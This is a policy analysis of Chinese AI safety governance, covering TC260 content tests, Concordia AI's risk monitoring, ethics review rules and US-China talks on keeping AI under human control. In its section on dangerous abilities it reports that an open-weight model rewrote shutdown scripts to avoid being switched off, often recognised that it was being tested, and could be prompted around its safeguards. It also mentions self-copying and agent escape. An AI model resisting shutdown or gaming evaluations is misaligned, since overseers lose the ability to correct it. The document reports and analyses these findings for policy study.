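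In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on how to run the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers then sample at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

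The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The group on socialist values accounts for at least 400 questions because it has eight risks. These include subverting state power, separatism and damage to the country's image, as well as terrorism, violence and obscenity. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all questions about politics.

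These tests check what a model says. They would catch a chatbot that praises separatism and might catch one that gives a recipe for a poison, but they don't measure whether a model could help a trained biologist or break into a server. In the 2024 document, TC260 asked developers to watch for deception, self-copying, and use in making malware or biological weapons, but it set no tests for them. The national standards that followed continued to focus on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

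An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI that commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. Because these duties fall on the state, companies have nothing to comply with now, though regulators can cite the article when they write stricter rules. The same issue covers TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which mention frontier risks only briefly.

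### Tests for dangerous abilities

China's closest equivalent to regular frontier-risk testing comes from outside the government. Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It runs each model through published benchmarks, some measuring dangerous abilities and others safeguards, and combines the scores into a Risk Index. A very capable model can therefore have a low index if its safeguards are strong. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports this result for the GPT and Claude families.

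In the platform's first results, from 2025, the highest risk index had risen over a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so the August rise may not be directly comparable with the earlier percentages.

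The platform is independent and not a state test, and a bad score has no legal consequence. A developer can ignore it.

DeepSeek recently went further and paid Concordia AI to assess one of its models, whose weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) anyone can download. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, covers tests in the four areas above and for harmful manipulation.

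The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and proprietary systems in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and could help troubleshoot laboratory work.

The results on control were less reassuring. Without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. TC260 had described this behaviour two months earlier, and the tests measured it in a leading Chinese model. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the safeguards, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 of those points, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails off.

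Concordia advised caution about the shutdown figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. Concordia also worked through the model's public interface and did not inspect its internals, so it could not determine why the model behaved as it did.

Even with those limits, DeepSeek's request for the assessment matters because the company had stayed out of the second round of industry safety commitments in 2025. The request supports the view in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. But no consequence follows from the assessment. The framework that Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory published in 2025 has a red zone, in which a developer should suspend development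 or deployment, but no Chinese regulator has adopted it as a rule.

### Ethics review

Ethics review, the initiative's other safety mechanism, has a firmer basis in law. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, which took effect on 1 December 2023. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The measures do not define "sensitive" precisely, so a company has some room to decide that it does not need a committee.

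An ethics review committee has at least seven members, including experts in the technology, ethics and law, and at least one person from outside the institution. An institution without a suitable committee can ask another institution's committee to review its project. For projects involving algorithms, members consider whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether there is a sensible plan for emergencies. They normally decide within 30 days, and may approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

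Some projects also need a second review, by experts whom a local authority or the relevant ministry brings together. The list has seven entries, three of which concern AI:

- systems joining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to *anquan* or personal health.

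After approval, the committee checks ordinary projects at least once a year and those on the list at least every six months. It can suspend or terminate a project if the risks change. Authorities can skip the second review where another approval process already covers ethics. A chatbot that has gone through the CAC's procedures may qualify for this exemption, in which case the content test could replace review by ethics experts.

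In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI, 人工智能科技伦理管理服务办法（试行）, and invited comments until 22 September. The draft applies the same system of committees and second reviews to AI research, and keeps the three AI entries on the list. Its main addition is service centres that could review projects for companies without their own committee and offer training and advice. These centres would help small companies most and could be more independent than a company's own committee, although a centre that depends on fees from the companies it reviews would have a similar conflict of interest.

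### A worked example: an agent that finds software flaws

Suppose a Beijing company has built an agent that finds security flaws in software and writes code to exploit them, and the company wants to publish the agent's weights. Defenders could use the agent to repair their systems, but attackers could use it to break into them.

Under the initiative, a company that develops an AI agent should ensure that the agent always remains under human control and that others can review, monitor and trace it. The company can do this while the agent runs on the company's own servers, but not once the weights are public. Read strictly, the initiative would rule out releasing the weights, but it also encourages open-source AI and is not binding.

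Framework 3.0 is more useful to the company's engineers. In it, TC260 warned that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticised closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them. Under the grading criteria, the agent's intelligence and its use in cybersecurity would both raise its risk level. The company could then work through the framework's guidelines for developers and its appendix on managing agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an earlier 90-page TC260 report on agents, which includes measures to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene. TC260 could not stop the company if it did none of this, and someone with the weights could undo most of the measures in the report.

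Under the ethics rules, a company whose work counts as sensitive needs approval from its own ethics committee, which could refuse or require the company to keep the weights private. Whether the agent needs a second review depends on how officials read the word *anquan* in the third entry on the list of work that requires one. If it covers cybersecurity, a highly autonomous agent that breaks into software seems to fit. If it means physical safety, as the mention of health beside it suggests, the agent is not on the list and only the company's committee reviews it. That committee would probably have approved the research long before anyone proposed publishing the weights, so its ability to stop publication depends largely on whether it treats publication as a change that needs a new decision.

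The content test might not apply, because the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China and it is doubtful that uploading model weights counts as one. A more relevant provision of the Cybersecurity Law, much older than the law's AI article, forbids supplying programs designed specifically for breaking into networks. A company could answer that its agent is also for defence. The company would also have to check the new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI concluded in October 2026 that these were "not the end of open weight".

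In August 2026 Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, announced GLM-5.3, a model that had found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company presented it as an "open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers commonly promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them. There is some evidence for this argument, as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the previous version of GLM to investigate a breach after American models refused to help.

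Zhipu also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. It held them back for a time because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and then published them. A user complained in a Hugging Face discussion, *More refusals than 5.2*, that the new model refused more requests than its predecessor. So Zhipu may have strengthened the safeguards, but people who want an attack tool will try to remove them. The main benefit of a delay may be the time it gives defenders to fix flaws the model has already found.

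### Is it content control under a safety label?

Critics of Chinese AI policy often say that "safety" there means censorship, and the mandatory tests are good evidence for this. The only safety test that most chatbots must pass before launch devotes at least a fifth of its question bank to a category that lists threats to the political system first. No binding rule requires a comparable test of whether a chatbot will help with biological weapons. The second entry on the ethics list, about guiding social consciousness, fits the same pattern, as does the state security minister's essay, which lists political security as the first risk.

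The frameworks are hard to explain as censorship alone. An official concerned only with political speech would have no reason to write about models that rewrite their own shutdown scripts or agents that start cyberattacks to finish a task. TC260 has added to this material with each version. Some of the rest of version 3.0 is political but has little to do with censorship. For instance, TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips, which makes sense only because *anquan* means both safety and security.

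The criticism accurately describes what the state enforces, but not what its experts worry about. One explanation is timing. The content rules date from 2023, when chatbots were new and their dangerous abilities were weak, and China had been regulating online speech for decades. Testing for biological or cyber risks requires specialists and secure facilities, and there is still no agreed pass mark. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had raised AI safety for discussion but had not decided its position.

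That explanation becomes less convincing each year the frameworks remain voluntary. The CAC already has a procedure for keeping a chatbot off the Chinese market, and it could add a test for dangerous abilities to that procedure without waiting for a general AI law. It would need a separate rule for open weights because they can spread without any company offering a service.

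## How Chinese leaders have used the human control formula since 2023

Two weeks after Xi announced the initiative, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, presented it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Wu spoke more about access than about danger, arguing that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI. But China also signed the summit's declaration, which warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This warning is much closer to what the scientists feared than anything in the initiative.

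Premier Li Qiang was blunter at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, where he said that people must control machines and not the other way round. He also said that AI development needed a red line that nobody should cross, but did not say where that line was.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the formula a regular part of Chinese diplomacy that March with the "Three Ensures", which call for ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. By "safe" Wang meant that AI should always be under human control, become more explainable and predictable, and be subject to rules and standards for assessing risks. By "fair" he meant a UN body for AI governance in which all countries take part. Wang's wording left out the R&D entities that the initiative had made responsible for human control. He also combined human control with China's other demands, so governments that liked the safety clause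 were also presented with the proposal for a UN body.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the Chinese participants: two foreign policy bodies, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the CAC. The list includes no military body, but the one firm result that year was on a military question. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

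Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before talks resumed in 2026, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is narrow, since a military could keep to it while using AI to interpret early-warning data or suggest targets, as long as a person made the final decision. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

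In April 2025, at the Politburo study session where Zheng Nanning lectured, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Three months later, the Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. One of the plan's thirteen points covers safety and resembles the initiative's fifth proposal, but is more detailed. Under it, countries should assess risks promptly, manage AI by type and tier, build a testing system, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. They should also secure training data, spend more on research and make AI services traceable.

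The safety point does not repeat the human control formula, and it has no thresholds or deadlines. Its most useful addition is sharing information about threats. A government can test models on its own, but it may learn too late about a dangerous failure abroad unless the other country tells it.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi gave his most detailed public remarks on the subject at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he attended in person for the first time. A provincial government published the official Chinese and English texts side by side as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026).

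The second of Xi's four main points was about risk. He called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). He said they should put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and that they should prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In Chinese, the last clause is identical to the initiative's wording.

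Xi's statement drew partly on earlier domestic policy. Monitoring, warning and emergency response came from the previous year's Politburo session. "Inherent and secondary" resembles the distinction in TC260's frameworks between flaws in the technology itself and knock-on effects on society. TC260 then borrowed from Xi in its September framework, which includes a principle that closely follows his sentence. Xi's change was to join domestic instructions to the diplomatic formula and recommend the result to other countries.

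The same paragraph ends with a call for countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This is an objection to American chip controls.

Xi refers to loss of control near the end of the speech, but the English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves this out. The official translation of the Chinese phrase, 防范失控的措施越要及时完善, is "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which Xinhua also carried in *Full text* (Xi, 2026).

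The Chinese wording is a little stronger. It says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (越……越……). The English wording mentions AI's "staggering speed" but gives only a general instruction to keep improving. Read literally, the Chinese implies that safety measures have to keep pace with capabilities, which is also what the scientists want. But Xi did not describe the measures or say what should happen if they fell behind.

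Xi did not define 失控 either. In ordinary Chinese the word can describe a car, a crowd or a price that is out of control. In a sentence about AI's rapid progress, it most naturally means AI escaping human direction, but Xi may also have meant AI spreading faster than officials can regulate it.

Elsewhere in the speech Xi asked how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think, a question that does not fit easily with the view of AI as a tool. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, a more favorable image than the runaway wild horse Zhang Jun had used in 2023.

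### What "control" can mean

In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds a further meaning, the preservation of human judgement and power as AI spreads, in an essay that the Party's main theoretical journal published the day before Xi's speech. The word can also mean technical command of a system, and each of these five meanings would lead to different rules.

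| Reading | What people would control | Evidence that would favour it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical command | How an AI system behaves, including whether it stops when told to | Compulsory tests for deception and resistance to shutdown; public money for alignment research |
| Political control | What AI tells the public and whom it helps to organise | New duties enforced mainly through content tests |
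| Cybersecurity | Access to AI systems, so that attackers cannot hijack them | Rules on protecting model weights and reporting break-ins, with little about how models behave |
| Domestic technology | The supply of chips, software and know-how | Purchasing rules that favour Chinese suppliers; export limits based on a model's strategic value |
| Human judgement | Decisions in courts, hospitals, schools and private life | Duties to leave certain decisions to people; limits on emotional dependence |

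These readings are compatible, and some evidence supports most of them. China's compulsory content tests for chatbots fit the political control reading, and its ban on AI partners for minors fits the concern for human judgement. The 2021 ethical norms, where the formula first appeared, support both the human judgement and technical command readings.

Arcesati considers Xi's use of 失控 (loss of control) new and interesting. Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general, and the speech was his first known mention of it for AI specifically. But Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it. The best hint of such a concern is the word "inherent", which could refer to flaws in a model's design. This hint is weak because TC260 also counts biased data and poor explainability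 as inherent risks, and a developer could fix both without addressing alignment.

The evidence has shifted somewhat since Arcesati wrote in July. TC260's September framework and the November article in *Qiushi* both raise alignment concerns, under whatever name. But Arcesati's doubt was about China's leaders, and Xi's reported remarks to Trump in September and November are no more specific than the formula. People who write guidance for the government clearly understand the problem, but it is still uncertain how much of that understanding has reached the leadership.

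Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, in a sentence with other governance topics. Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai, and had discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks Chinese officials could treat the dangers of advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged behind, but now that those models are close to the frontier, China faces those dangers from its own models. Lu also thinks a country that wants to lead on global governance has to engage with other countries' concerns.

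Lu and Arcesati disagree less than they seem to, since a government can take safety more seriously without adopting the international community's view of the main danger. Lu also leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

The best way to tell would be to look for decisions in which the government gives up something valuable. A government that feared losing control of AI would at some point have to delay or restrict a valuable Chinese model, while one that mainly wanted a better reputation could give speeches and found international organisations. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expects something like this, with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Those tests would strongly support Lu if they cover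 deception and dangerous abilities, but would support the political reading if they mostly add questions about politics.

Open-source AI is another test, and the signs are mixed. In the speech Xi again encouraged developers to share their models openly. Schaefer thinks one reason is that this could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, even though the risks of open release grow as models improve. When limits on foreign access to Chinese models were still only a rumour, Arcesati asked whether they would come from concern about alignment or from fear of leaking know-how. The export controls that followed in the autumn fit the second explanation better, though not perfectly. They may keep a dangerous model from some foreign users, but they don't help a developer in China control its own system.

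### The talks with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Official contact had lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University, calls that gap "remarkable" given the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems.

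The leaders met again at the White House on 24 September. Trump said that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xinhua's account of the talks does not support his claim about China. According to Xinhua, Xi proposed further dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, joint work against misuse, and 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控, roughly "maintaining human management and control of AI technology".

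This varied the formula by using 管控, a more administrative word than the usual 控制. Xi used it again in November for managing disagreements between the two countries. The word suggests supervising a technology more than being able to stop a machine. But the standard wording returned two months later, so the change may have been only stylistic.

The September summit produced one practical measure. The White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

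Such a channel could matter if people lost control of a system. For example, if an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and broke into a power company's network in the other, the victim's government might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if the country the agent came from admitted the accident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

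### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's readout, which the CAC posted on its website, Xi said that China and the United States should improve communication and coordination, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi returned to the initiative's original wording on human control, but he assigned the duty to the two governments, whereas the initiative had assigned it to developers.

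In the readout, Xi mentioned AI in one sentence, after trade, Taiwan, drugs and telephone fraud. Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xi used the ordinary Chinese term for AI, although the White House had announced in September that both sides would use Trump's term. The readout does not mention military AI, guardrails or any joint safety measure.

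Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). While it holds this position, the United States could in principle still reach a bilateral agreement with China, but it could not join the UN-centred system that Chinese officials have promoted since 2023.

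Several headlines that week announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase from Trump's interview with the American broadcaster NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that the two leaders had not discussed a definition. His exact wording is uncertain because BigGo Finance seems to have translated some of his remarks back into English. It quotes him as calling trade relations "very unbalanced", while the Straits Times reporter Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes him as saying "very lopsided".

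The next day Trump went further, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The Chinese readout confirms neither statement. There is no good evidence yet that the two governments agreed on any guardrails, and Trump's remarks are best read as his description of a friendly conversation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also includes two narrower versions from the same interview: that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

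Bessent's versions differ on whether a drone may choose its own target. If humans must take part in every military decision, it may not. If they must take part only in launching major operations, a commander could approve an attack and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds is involved but may not be in control. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

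Bessent's account is plausible, because the Chinese government has said since 2021 that weapon systems must be under human control. But while both governments put their Lima agreement on nuclear weapons in writing, the evidence for Shenzhen is an American official's interview and a readout that does not mention the subject.

Even a firm agreement on weapons would not cover most of Xi's formula, because controlling a decision is a different problem from controlling an AI system. A navy could require an admiral to approve every strike and still rely on a planning system that hides its mistakes from the admiral. It could also order a system to fire without human approval, even if that system always followed orders and was easy to correct and switch off. Rules about military decisions also wouldn't apply to a civilian model that copied itself out of a company's servers.

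Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the military understanding in writing.
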